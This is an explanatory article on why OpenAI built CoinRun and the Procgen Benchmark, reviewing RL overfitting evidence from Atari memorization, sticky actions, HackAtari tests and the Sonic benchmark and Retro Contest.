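# CoinRun and the Procgen Benchmark: Why OpenAI Built Them and What They First Showed

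## Reinforcement learning and the habit of testing on the training environment

CoinRun is a simple video game, and the Procgen Benchmark is a set of sixteen such games, including CoinRun. OpenAI released CoinRun in December 2018 and Procgen in December 2019 to test agents, which are programs that learn to play by trial and error. A computer program generates the levels in all of these games, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on levels not used in training. At the time, most researchers in the field trained an agent on a game and then reported its score on the same levels. OpenAI's researchers considered such scores weak evidence of skill and built the two benchmarks to address this problem.

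### How an agent learns a game

In one kind of platform game, a character starts at the left edge of a level, jumps over pits and monsters, and finishes by touching a coin at the right edge. In the terms of OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, a teaching text on reinforcement learning (RL), the program playing the game is the agent and the game is its environment. At each timestep, the agent receives an observation (the picture on the screen) and responds with an action (a combination of buttons). The game then advances a fraction of a second and returns a new picture and a reward, which is a number, for example 1 when the character touches the coin and 0 at every other timestep.

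An episode is one attempt at the level, which ends when the character dies, reaches the coin or runs out of time. The return is the total reward over the episode. In this game it is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so an agent's average return over many episodes is the share of attempts that succeed.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. The policy may choose one button for each observation or give each button a probability. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy comes from a neural network with many adjustable numbers, and learning changes those numbers to increase the expected return. Nobody shows the agent the right button, so an agent that falls into a pit gets a 0 and no hint as to whether it jumped too late or should have waited for a monster to pass. Many algorithms also discount future rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below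 1 for every timestep of delay. At the start of a level, a coin 200 timesteps away counts for 13% of its reward with a factor of 0.99 and 82% with a factor of 0.999.

The agents in OpenAI's experiments read the screen through a convolutional network. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that such a network applies learned filters across a grid of data to pick out local patterns. In a picture, these might be the edge of a platform or the outline of a monster. Further layers combine the patterns into a representation that the agent uses to choose a button.

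Two families of learning algorithm recur in the experiments. One is the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The network predicts the discounted return that will follow each available action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally a random one. It also stores past play and trains on random samples from it, because consecutive frames are too similar to learn from efficiently.

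Rainbow is DQN with six later improvements added. One more often replays the experiences from which the network still has the most to learn, and another predicts the whole spread of possible returns instead of their average. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) found in *Rainbow* that the combination beat DQN and all the published variants they compared it with on a set of 57 Atari games.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. The agent plays for a while, then PPO updates the network to make actions that turned out better than expected more probable, and the agent plays again. In its announcement of PPO, OpenAI warned that small updates make progress hopelessly slow and large ones can ruin a policy that was working. PPO therefore gives no additional reward for changing an action's probability by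 more than a set fraction, usually 10 or 20 percent, in one round of updates.

### Overfitting and the generalization gap

The objection to how researchers scored these algorithms comes from supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from examples paired with the right answers, such as photographs labeled "cat" or "dog". Before training, researchers there divide their examples into a training set, which the program learns from, and a test set, which they use to measure the accuracy that counts. They do this because a large network can overfit. It can reach near-perfect accuracy on its training photographs by storing accidental details of each one, such as a carpet or a watermark, and then fail on photographs without those details. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, pointed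 out that researchers had developed most of the tools for detecting and treating overfitting for supervised learning.

Carrying the idea over to games takes only a substitution of levels for photographs. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the generalization gap of a policy in the way most of the field uses it:

generalization gap = mean return on the training levels − mean return on the test levels

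(In supervised learning the subtraction usually runs the other way, because researchers there measure errors, where lower is better.)

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained agents on 100 levels of the platform game CoinRun, then tested them with learning switched off on new levels from the same source. The agents finished about 99 percent of the training levels and 67 percent of the new ones. If finishing a level scores 1 and failing scores 0, their mean return was about 0.99 in training and 0.67 in testing, a gap of 0.32. About a third of the ability they showed in training did not carry over to new levels.

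Testing an agent on new levels without further training on them is called zero-shot testing. The precision of a result depends on the number of test levels. With 100 levels, a success rate of 67 percent has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the agent's true rate could easily be 60 or 75 percent. OpenAI used 10,000 test episodes for each of its CoinRun results, which reduces this source of error to less than half a point.

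The gap is also easy to misread. An agent that presses buttons at random does equally badly on old and new levels, so its gap is zero. An agent that finishes 99 percent of its training levels and 75 percent of new ones has a gap of 24 points, while one that finishes 70 and 68 percent has a gap of only 2, yet the first agent is better at new levels. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test performance as the main measure and the gap as a supplement. The gap isolates overfitting only if the training and test levels come from the same source. If the test levels happen to be harder, some of the gap is due to their difficulty.

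### Scoring agents on what they trained on

Reinforcement learning researchers mostly had no separate test set. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI criticized the field's tendency to "train on the test set". OpenAI repeated the criticism that December, when it released CoinRun. In *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, a blog post with the same title as the CoinRun paper, the company noted that researchers knew their agents overfit but still scored them on the environments they had trained on, and compared this to "testing on your training set in supervised learning".

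The criticism that researchers tested agents on their training environments was fair, and it applied to OpenAI's own work. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two rival algorithms on 49 Atari games using two measures, both taken entirely from the training run: the average reward per episode over all of training, and the average over the last 100 episodes. PPO won the most games on the first measure, with 30, but on the second it won 19 and a rival won 28. Hessel and colleagues paused learning at intervals to evaluate Rainbow, and they started some of their final test episodes from positions that human players had reached, in part to see how far an agent had overfit to its own way of playing. But they still tested each agent on the game it had trained on. Kirk and colleagues found that testing on the training environment was still common in 2021, both on Atari and on the simulated robots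 of the physics engine MuJoCo.

When the training and test environments are identical, the generalization gap is zero by definition, no matter how much the agent has overfit.

Suppose two agents finish one level of a platform game every time. The first jumps whenever a pit comes close. The second has in effect stored a list of button presses: right for 40 timesteps, jump, right for 25, jump again. As long as the level never changes and the game contains no randomness, both agents have an average return of 1. If the first pit is moved a few steps to the left, the second agent falls into it. In intermediate cases, a network may respond to the picture on the screen but to the wrong part of it, for instance a cloud that happens to hang just before the second pit. Because all three strategies earn the same reward, the reward does not steer the learning algorithm toward the skill of jumping over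 pits.

In the Procgen paper, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) express the resulting doubt about Atari by asking, for each game, whether the agent has learned a relevant skill or has more or less memorized particular sequences of play. One would expect a high score in either case.

The older practice has some merit. DeepMind's researchers tested the first DQN on seven Atari games and Rainbow on 57, in each case using one network design and one group of settings for all the games. That is good evidence that the learning algorithm works on many different games, which was a large part of what they wanted to know. Memorization is also not a defect in a program that will only ever face the environment it trained in. But these scores don't show how well the trained agent will do anywhere else, which is what anyone who hopes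 to train a robot in simulation and then use it in a building needs to know.

The habit probably also discouraged the use of regularization, a group of techniques common in supervised learning that are meant to reduce overfitting by changing how a model is trained. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that researchers seldom used these techniques in deep reinforcement learning because they offered no visible benefit when training and testing used the same levels. A method that lowered the training score a little but raised the score on new levels a lot would have looked like a mistake.

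### Levels made by a program

A commercial game has only as many levels as its designers made, which limits how many can be set aside for testing. Procedural generation can create more. *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* (Risi and Togelius, 2019) defines it as the algorithmic creation of game content, such as levels, maps, quests or characters, but not the engine that runs the game. Most generators make random choices within rules, though Risi and Togelius do not count mere shuffling as procedural generation.

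Game developers had used procedural generation for decades. The makers of *Rogue* (1980) wanted to be surprised by their own game, so they wrote a program that built a new dungeon for every session. *Elite* (1984) fit thousands of planets on a home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory by rebuilding each star system when the player visited it instead of storing it in full. The program rebuilt the system from a random seed, a number that fixes all the generator's random choices. *Minecraft* creates a new world at the start of each game. A generator's rules can also guarantee that its levels are playable. *Spelunky*, a platform game, assembles levels from hand-made pieces in patterns that always leave an unbroken path from entrance to exit.

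A researcher can use one generator to produce any number of training and test levels. Risi and Togelius expect a second benefit during training. An agent that meets many varied levels gains less from the quirks of any one, so it should learn what the levels have in common. Using a generator doesn't guarantee either benefit, though. An agent trained on 100 generated levels can still memorize them, and the researcher will find out only by testing it on others.

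Another drawback of a generator that varies everything at once is that the score does not show whether an agent failed on a new level because of the layout, the colours or the speed of a monster. Kirk and colleagues therefore argue that benchmarks should combine procedural generation with factors that the researcher can set one at a time.

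## Atari games: high scores from memorized actions

In 2015 the creators of the field's standard Atari benchmark reported that a program that stored sequences of button presses and replayed the best one had outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Replaying worked because the benchmark's software ran each game exactly the same way every time.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

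The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling introduced in 2013, lets a program play dozens of games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. ALE uses the Stella emulator to run the original game code. The agent chooses among the console's 18 joystick and button combinations, and its reward is the points it scores. Most researchers let the agent choose only once every four or five frames and repeat the action in between, so 50 million frames of play amount to 12.5 or 10 million timesteps.

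Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, give three reasons for using these games. They are varied enough to require general competence, they are interesting and challenging for people, and an independent company designed them, so researchers could not tailor them to a favourite algorithm. DQN's success on Atari led to hundreds of papers. Training for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play at normal speed, became a common standard because DQN's developers had done it. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, still describe the Arcade Learning Environment as the primary benchmark in reinforcement learning.

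The ALE's creators tried to keep researchers from overfitting their algorithms to particular games. They named five training games for tuning an algorithm's settings and kept the other games for testing. Later researchers followed this rule inconsistently, and some tuned their settings separately for each game. Even when followed, the rule doesn't prevent an agent from memorizing a game, because researchers still train and score each agent on the same game.

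Memorizing an Atari game is unusually easy. The console had no source of randomness, and the ALE adds code that starts each game in the same state every time. So in almost all the games, the same sequence of actions always produces the same images and score.

### How the Brute works

Some of the same researchers wrote a program called the Brute to exploit this. It learns nothing about aliens, cars or pits. Instead it keeps a tree of everything it has tried, in which the root is the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each point stands for one exact sequence of actions since the start. (Formally, the sequence also includes the screens that followed. In a deterministic game the same actions always produce the same screens, so only the actions create new branches.)

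In each episode, the Brute starts at the root and takes the action with the highest value on record, then does the same at the next point, and so continues along the best sequence it knows. At every point there is a small chance, under 1 percent and shrinking as visits accumulate, that it takes a random action instead. If that action is new, the Brute has left its tree. With no records to consult, it presses buttons at random until the game ends. It then adds the new branch to the tree and works backward from the last action to the first, updating the value of each:

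value of an action = reward it brought + value of the best known action at the next point

Suppose the first episode consists of the actions right, jump and right, with rewards of 0, 10 and 0. Working backward, the Brute gives the last action a value of 0, the jump 10 and the first action 10. In the second episode it repeats right and jump, then happens to try left and gains 5 points. Left has a value of 5, which raises both the jump and the first action to 15. The third episode will probably begin right, jump, left.

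In a game with randomness, the Brute would need many samples to estimate such values, because the same action can turn out differently each time. Without randomness, one sample gives the exact value, and the best sequence on record can only improve. Machado and colleagues observe that single actions have little effect in most Atari games, which also helps the Brute, because it can search narrowly around one promising sequence instead of exploring every detail.

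They compared the Brute with DQN and with Sarsa(λ), an older algorithm that here estimated the value of actions from hand-designed features, such as the relative positions of coloured blobs on the screen. Each algorithm played the ALE's five training games for 50 million frames. They ran the Brute and Sarsa 24 times per game and DQN, which needs more computing power, 5 times. Then they repeated the experiment with sticky actions, a setting that makes the software sometimes repeat the agent's previous action. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training.

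| Game | Brute, sticky off | Brute, sticky on | Sarsa, sticky off | Sarsa, sticky on | DQN, sticky off | DQN, sticky on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

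With sticky actions off, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders but lost the other three games. This was weaker than its 45 wins out of 55, which came from a different evaluation protocol. It scored almost nothing in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, even though the game doesn't demand much skill. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) lists a score of 23.0 for the best single action, presumably holding the joystick up for the whole game. The Brute probably failed because random presses seldom take the chicken all the way across, and until they do, the Brute has no points to build on.

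### Sticky actions and their alternatives

Sticky actions are the remedy that Machado and colleagues built into a new version of the ALE. On every frame, the software executes

- the action the agent has chosen, with probability 1 − ς;
- the action it executed on the previous frame, with probability ς.

"Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" sets the stickiness ς to 0.25. When an agent switches actions, the new action takes effect at once 75 percent of the time, one frame late 19 percent of the time, and later than that 6 percent of the time. The average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. That makes little difference to a player who reacts to the screen, but it ruins a stored sequence. If the sequence switches actions 20 times, the chance that every switch happens on time is 0.75^20, or about 0.3 percent.

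The Brute's scores fell by 96 percent on Asterix and 90 percent on Space Invaders. DQN's score fell by 11 percent on Asterix and changed by 3 percent or less on the other games. Machado and colleagues conclude that the change substantially affected only the Brute. That is broadly right, although Sarsa's scores fell by 10 to 19 percent on four of the five games. These drops don't necessarily mean that Sarsa had memorized anything, because delayed actions also make a game slightly harder to control.

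Researchers had already tried other ways to discourage memorization. DQN's developers began each test episode with a random number of "no-ops", timesteps on which the agent does nothing. Others started test episodes from positions that human players had reached, as Hessel and colleagues later did in some of their tests of Rainbow. Both methods leave the agent in full control of its actions, and human starts test it in a wide range of situations. But after the start, the game is as deterministic as before. With up to 30 no-ops there are at most 31 different openings, so a program like the Brute could store a good sequence of actions for each. In Freeway the no-ops have no effect. Human starts also make scores hard to compare, because an agent that joins a game of Pong halfway through can't win all 21 points.

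Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones would also defeat the Brute, but it would hurt agents that had memorized nothing. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one random move can send the character over the edge. With sticky actions, an agent can most likely stay safe by letting go of the joystick before it reaches the edge.

Castro, Moitra and colleagues at Google soon turned sticky actions on by default in *Dopamine* (2018), a software package for reinforcement learning. In their comparison, sticky actions typically lowered the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, but Rainbow still scored higher. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) retrained Rainbow under all the rules Machado and colleagues recommend and compared it with human world records. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the world record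 100 percent, Rainbow's median fell from the 4.20 percent implied by its published scores to 2.61 percent. But the new rules also made all 18 actions available in every game and removed the signal for a lost life, so sticky actions may account for only part of the drop.

### DQN on other versions of the same game

No fixed sequence of presses works reliably under sticky actions, so the DQN agents trained with them must have been responding to the screen. This does not prove that the agents in the first experiment did the same, because Machado and colleagues trained new agents for the second experiment instead of testing the first ones with sticky actions. But DQN reached nearly the same scores with sticky actions, so replay is unlikely to explain its scores in the original games.

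An agent can respond to the screen and still have learned very little that carries over to other situations. The designers of sticky actions wanted to leave the games' difficulty unchanged, and the setting adds no new layouts, enemies or rules. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI argue that sticky actions therefore address the problem "only superficially", because agents keep meeting nearly identical states. They make the same objection to a proposal to replace the plain backgrounds of Atari games with natural video, which changes most of the pixels but leaves the aliens arriving in the same formation. Experiments on mazes in 2018 supported the objection, since agents often overfit despite randomness like that of sticky actions. OpenAI later measured the effect of Atari's fixed order of levels by imitating it in its own games.

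A direct test is to change the game. The Atari 2600 had switches that set a game's mode and difficulty, and the new version of the ALE let researchers use them. It offers 414 combinations of mode and difficulty across the 48 games that have more than one. Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default version of each of four games, then tested it without further training on nine other versions. For comparison, they trained new agents on each of those nine versions for the same number of frames. Each figure below is an average over five runs.

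| Test version | Agent trained on the default version | Agent trained on the test version |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: some cars change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway: more and faster traffic, with buses | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Freeway: the same traffic, and a collision sends the chicken back to the start | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Hero: starts at level 5 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 |
| Hero: starts at level 10 | 33.9 | 326.1 |
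| Breakout: bricks invisible until hit | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders: shields move sideways | 258.9 | 753.6 |
| Space Invaders: moving shields and a wider ship | 140.4 | 698.5 |
| Space Invaders: aliens invisible until hit | 179.0 | 518.0 |

DQN scored 31.4 on the default version of Freeway and half that when some of the cars sped up and slowed down. With heavier traffic, it did worse than an agent that repeats one action, which scores 5.0. In Hero, where the player searches a mine for trapped miners, DQN scored 9,034 on the default version and 82.1 when it started at level 5, compared with 75.8 for repeating one action. The exception was Breakout, where DQN kept well over half of its score even when it could no longer see the bricks, perhaps because the player mainly has to follow the ball.

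Some of these versions are harder than the default games, and the second column of scores helps separate difficulty from overfitting. In Freeway, even the agents trained with heavy traffic failed, so that result reveals little about overfitting. Space Invaders with moving shields was no harder to learn than the default game, yet agents trained on the default game scored only a third as much on this version as agents trained on it. The Hero result is less clear. Agents trained on the default game could reach level 3 and sometimes level 4, so they had never seen level 5. Farebrother and colleagues note that level 5 adds very few new game mechanics, and they suspect that the agents had memorized routes through the earlier levels.

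They also tested the agents every 500,000 frames during training. In the two versions of Freeway with heavier traffic, scores first rose along with the agents' skill at the default game, then fell as training on it continued. This pattern is a classic sign of overfitting in supervised learning. It did not appear clearly in the other three games.

Two standard regularization methods helped a little: dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and a penalty on large network weights. Together they raised the score on Freeway with changing car speeds from 15.8 to 20.6 and the score on Space Invaders with moving shields from 258.9 to 456.0, but lowered the score on Breakout from 43.4 to 31.0. On most versions, agents trained directly on the test version still did better. The benefit was larger when the regularized agents continued training on the new version. After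 another 50 million frames on Freeway with heavier traffic, they scored 25.4, while agents trained only on that version for 100 million frames scored 7.5.

### Easier games, lower scores: tests from 2025 and 2026

A lower score on a harder game may only reflect the added difficulty, so a group centred on the Technical University of Darmstadt has tested agents on games that it made easier. Its tool, first described in *HackAtari* (2024), overwrites parts of the console's memory while a game runs. In one version of Freeway, all the cars stand still. In one version of Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs to her joey, there are no monkeys or falling coconuts. Other changes are so slight that players often miss them, such as moving the shields in Space Invaders one pixel to the right.

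With this tool, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents that had trained for 200 million frames with a stickiness of 0.25. Besides DQN and PPO, they included IMPALA, a method that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once and that used a more complex network here. They measured the change in each agent's lead over random play:

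performance change = (lead on the changed game − lead on the original game) ÷ size of the lead on the original game

A value of −0.5 means that the agent has lost half its lead over random play, and −1 means that it does no better than random. When 15 games were each changed in one way, IMPALA lost more than half its lead on 10 of them. All the other deep learning algorithms did worse overall.

About 130 people then played the same games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for 15 minutes, and then played the changed version for 15 minutes. Average scores were higher on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, which gained larger rewards but also police cars that chase the player, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, which had a different maze.

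The comparison with people is uneven because the human players had 15 minutes to get used to the new version, while the agents could not learn during the test. Blüml and colleagues also chose the 15 games partly because most agents had done badly on the changed versions, so the result of 10 out of 15 does not estimate how often this happens in Atari games generally. On a broader set of about 30 changes to 17 games, every algorithm's score fell, but IMPALA's average stayed above that of expert human players. Still, removing dangers from a game should not hurt an agent that has learned to play it, and these agents had all trained with sticky actions.

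A possible explanation comes from Pong, where the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's position is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work by members of the group had found that agents use the position of the opponent's paddle to return the ball. When the researchers froze the opponent each time the ball travelled toward the agent, performance dropped, even though the ball was still visible and the opponent was no harder to beat. Such an agent is not replaying a sequence, and sticky actions would never expose its reliance on the opponent's paddle, because the opponent follows the ball whether or not the agent's moves arrive late.

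Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture. Colour changes hardly affected them, and one type, which chooses its actions with decision trees, lost less than 30 percent on 9 of the 15 games. Most gameplay changes still caused large losses, so the trouble isn't only visual.

In October 2026, Delfosse and colleagues tested a wider range of changes. They rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch so they could change things that HackAtari cannot, such as the position of the ladders in Kangaroo. They trained PPO on 15 of the rewritten games, with three runs of 10 million timesteps per game, and tested it on changed versions without further training. Performance fell on most of the changed versions, including simplified ones and some that changed only how objects looked. These results are weaker evidence about well-trained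 agents, because sticky actions were off during training and the agents had only a fifth of the experience of the 2025 agents.

Other researchers have started to run similar tests. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses HackAtari to test agents trained on 13 original games, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes the colours of the bricks in Breakout.

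All of these tests depend on someone's judgment about which changes leave the task the same. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some modifications alter a game's goal or its best strategy, which makes a drop in score hard to interpret. The drops are also not strictly generalization gaps, because the original and changed games are not drawn from the same distribution. The console's own switches provide fewer than nine versions per game on average, which is little material for measuring such a gap.

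## Sonic the Hedgehog: training and test levels from a commercial game

An Atari game has only a few versions, but a platform game for a later console may have dozens of levels with the same rules and controls. In April 2018, five OpenAI researchers divided levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games into a training set and a test set. Three of the five, Christopher Hesse, Oleg Klimov and John Schulman, also co-wrote the CoinRun paper that December, in which the researchers call the Sonic benchmark their most direct inspiration.

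Nichol and colleagues wanted a set of tasks similar enough that practice on some would help with the others. Some earlier researchers had looked for such transfer in artificial tasks, but these differed from study to study, which made algorithms hard to compare. Others had looked for it between Atari games and typically found small gains, perhaps because the games have little in common.

### Gym Retro

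The benchmark runs on Gym Retro, OpenAI's software that turns old console games into reinforcement learning environments. An emulator runs the original game. Gym Retro adds snapshots of the console's memory from which episodes can start, a file listing the memory locations of values such as the score, and a "scenario", which defines the reward and the end of an episode. A researcher can therefore reward an agent for moving right, for example, without rewriting the game's code.

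OpenAI had tried to build a large collection of games in 2016 with a system called Universe. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), which announced a competition based on the Sonic benchmark, reported that the company had not gotten good results with Universe. That system could run games only in real time, and the way it detected a game's state from the screen was often unreliable.

The first version of Gym Retro covered 62 Atari games and 30 for the Sega Genesis, a console with more than 500 times the Atari 2600's memory. The full version followed in May with over 1,000 games. OpenAI wrote in *Gym Retro* (2018) that transfer between levels of one game was the easier problem, and that it hoped to use the larger collection to study transfer between different games. OpenAI archived the software in May 2026, but Mathieu Poliquin maintains a successor, *Stable Retro* (2026).

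### The levels and the reward

Each Sonic game is divided into zones, most of which have two or three acts. Each zone has its own scenery and objects, such as levers, swings and doors that open when the player jumps on a button. The acts within a zone mostly share these but have different layouts. Nichol and colleagues counted each act as a level. They excluded acts that contained only a boss fight or did not suit their reward function, leaving 58 levels.

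For the test set, OpenAI randomly chose 11 zones with more than one act and held out one random act from each. The other 47 levels formed the training set. For instance, Acts 1 and 3 of Green Hill Zone are training levels, and Act 2 is a test level. An agent has therefore usually seen a test level's objects and textures before, but in a different arrangement.

A timestep lasts four frames, or about a fifteenth of a second. The benchmark uses a mild form of sticky actions that delays each action by one frame with a probability of 25 percent. An episode ends when the player loses a life, reaches the end of the level or has played for 4,500 timesteps, which is five minutes.

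The reward depends on how far to the right the player gets:

score = 9,000 × (distance from the start ÷ length of the level) + speed bonus

Only agents that finish a level get the speed bonus, which starts at 1,000 and falls steadily to zero at 4,500 timesteps. An agent that dies halfway through a level scores 4,500, while one that finishes in 1,500 timesteps scores 9,000 plus a bonus of 667.

Rewarding distance gives an agent feedback almost immediately, but it can also mislead the agent. In Act 2 of Labyrinth Zone, the player has to go back to the left to advance. An average player takes 20 to 30 seconds to get through this detour, and the total reward stays below its earlier peak until then. In their own experiments, Nichol and colleagues stopped penalizing agents for going back and rewarded them only for getting farther than before in the same episode. The agents still had to learn when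 to turn around, and one PPO agent instead learned to slip through a level's walls.

### Practice on the test levels

An algorithm may train on the 47 training levels for as long as its developers like. It then plays each test level for 1 million timesteps. It may keep learning during that time, but it cannot carry anything over from one test level to another. Its score for a level is the average over all the episodes it played, including the first ones, when it plays poorly. The final result is the average over the 11 test levels.

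An agent can practice on each test level for a million timesteps, which is more than 18 hours of play, or at least 222 attempts at the same level. Nichol and colleagues wanted something easier than a zero-shot test but harder than unlimited practice, which would give an agent little need for earlier experience. The disadvantage is that the score combines what an agent learned on the training levels with how quickly it learns a new one.

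The table shows results for two learning algorithms, with and without prior training on the 47 levels, and for people and a simple script called JERK. The "final" column gives the programs' scores at the end of their practice.

| Player | Prior practice on training levels | Average score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 1,489 | 1,755 |
| JERK | None | 1,904 | 2,307 |
| Rainbow | None | 2,749 | 3,706 |
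| Rainbow, jointly trained | Yes | 2,969 | 3,704 |
| PPO, jointly trained | Yes | 3,128 | 3,926 |
| People | 2 hours | 7,438 | – |

The human score comes from four people who played each test level for one hour. They scored more than twice as much as the best program, though they had about an eighteenth as much practice on each level.

### JERK: a script that ignores the screen

JERK, short for "Just Enough Retained Knowledge", uses neither a neural network nor the screen image. It presses right for 100 timesteps, jumping now and then. If this brings no reward, it presses left for 70 timesteps, jumping periodically, then presses right again. After the episode, it stores the actions up to the point where the total reward was highest.

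At the start of every later episode, JERK either explores in the same way or replays the stored sequence with the best average reward. The probability of a replay starts at 25 percent and rises steadily to 100 percent, so JERK only replays during the last quarter of its million timesteps.

JERK scored higher than PPO without prior training on 7 of the 11 test levels, and on 3 levels it beat every learning algorithm, jointly trained or not. Nichol and colleagues attribute its lead over PPO to its perfect memory and to a way of exploring that suits Sonic. Replay worked even though sticky actions had ruined the Brute's scores on Atari games. The Sonic version of sticky actions never delays an action by more than one frame, and a sequence that is mostly running to the right probably still works despite small timing errors.

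The result is awkward for a benchmark meant to test generalization. A program that starts with no experience and can't see the level did better than a standard learning algorithm, because 18 hours is enough time to find and store a decent route. Nichol and colleagues were concerned that mastering a Sonic level involves some memorization and that tricks specific to Sonic might outperform general methods.

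### Joint training and fine-tuning

In joint training, one network learns all the training levels at once. Nichol and colleagues ran 188 copies of the games in parallel, each with one of the 47 levels, and averaged the updates from all of them so that every level had equal influence. This took hundreds of millions of timesteps. They then fine-tuned the network on each test level, starting the million timesteps of practice with the trained network instead of one with random settings.

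Joint training more than doubled PPO's average score and raised its score on 10 of the 11 levels. On Act 2 of Green Hill Zone, the score rose from 2,478 to 8,769, above the human average of 8,166. But on Act 3 of Star Light Zone, it fell from 2,134 to 1,445, even though the network had learned to play the zone's other two acts fairly well.

Rainbow gained only 8 percent from joint training, not much more than the variation between runs. By the end of practice, jointly trained Rainbow did no better than Rainbow without prior training. The experiment shows that PPO can transfer something useful to new levels, but by the end of practice jointly trained PPO was only 6 percent ahead of Rainbow without prior training.

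Nichol and colleagues also tested the PPO network at intervals during joint training. For about the first 50 million timesteps, more joint training led to better scores on the test levels after fine-tuning. After that, the network kept improving on the training levels, but its fine-tuned test scores stopped rising, which the researchers describe as the start of overfitting. Its zero-shot scores on the test levels had levelled off after only the first few million timesteps.

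In December 2018, OpenAI wrote that its Sonic agents had been "great at the training levels" but had done poorly on the test levels without fine-tuning. The description of the training results is generous, since PPO averaged 5,084 on the training levels at the end of joint training. It scored above 9,000 on 9 of them and below 3,000 on 16. Many of the levels were too hard for it, even with unlimited practice.

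Later work found that agents had learned to rely on details of the display and scenery instead of learning skill. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on the 47 levels until they scored about 5,000. On the unseen levels, agents with a small image network averaged 1,052 and agents with a deeper one averaged 1,130. (These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because the agents began from several points in each test level.) The researchers then mapped which parts of the picture most influenced the agents' choices, and found that the timer, scoreboard, clouds and background textures stood out. All of these change as Sonic advances through a level, so an agent can use them to work out where it is without looking at the obstacles.

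Two further experiments confirmed that the scoreboard mattered. Agents that saw only the scoreboard still scored 5,000 on the training levels. When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, scores on unseen levels rose by 8 and 11 percent, to 1,141 and 1,250. These gains are larger than the variation between runs, but they leave most of the gap between training and unseen levels unexplained.

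### The Retro Contest

OpenAI held a public contest on the benchmark from April 5 to June 5, 2018. Entrants could train their programs on any games or data, and OpenAI then ran the programs for a million timesteps on levels made for the contest. According to OpenAI's *Retro Contest: Results* (2018), 923 teams registered and 229 submitted at least one program.

During the contest, a public leaderboard showed scores on five levels that OpenAI had made in a level editor. Teams submitted about 20 times on average, and each time they received a score and a video of their program on one of the levels. OpenAI realized that teams could easily overfit to these five levels, so it ranked the top 10 teams on 11 new levels built by skilled designers, with three runs per level. Their order changed only a little from the public leaderboard.

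| Entry | Final score |
|---|---|
| Dharmaraja | 4,692 |
| mistake | 4,446 |
| aborg | 4,430 |
| whatever | 4,274 |
| Students of Plato | 4,269 |
| OpenAI's jointly trained PPO | 4,070 |
| OpenAI's jointly trained Rainbow | 3,843 |
| OpenAI's Rainbow | 3,498 |

These scores are not comparable with those in the benchmark report because they come from different levels. OpenAI's own three programs scored 27 to 30 percent higher on the contest levels than on the original test levels. The winning score of 4,692, out of a maximum of 10,000, was 15 percent higher than the 4,070 that OpenAI's jointly trained PPO scored on the same contest levels.

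The winners, a six-person team from Alibaba and Nanjing University, modified OpenAI's jointly trained PPO. Their agent saw the game in colour, could use more button combinations and received an extra reward for reaching new screens. Alexandre Borghi, who came third, also started from jointly trained PPO and added training levels from Sonic games for two other consoles. The second-placed team did not use the training levels. It improved Rainbow's settings and network, and found that joint training made its results worse.

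OpenAI took the results as evidence that "one can't cheat through this problem", because the best entries used general learning methods rather than tricks specific to Sonic. That holds for the top three, but a script could still do respectably further down the ranking. *OpenAI Retro Contest Analysis* (2018), written by a contestant, reports that JERK beat both PPO and Rainbow on the five leaderboard levels, although he ran PPO only once. After he made a few changes to JERK, such as having it continue to run right when the stored sequence ended, his best run reached 4,308.

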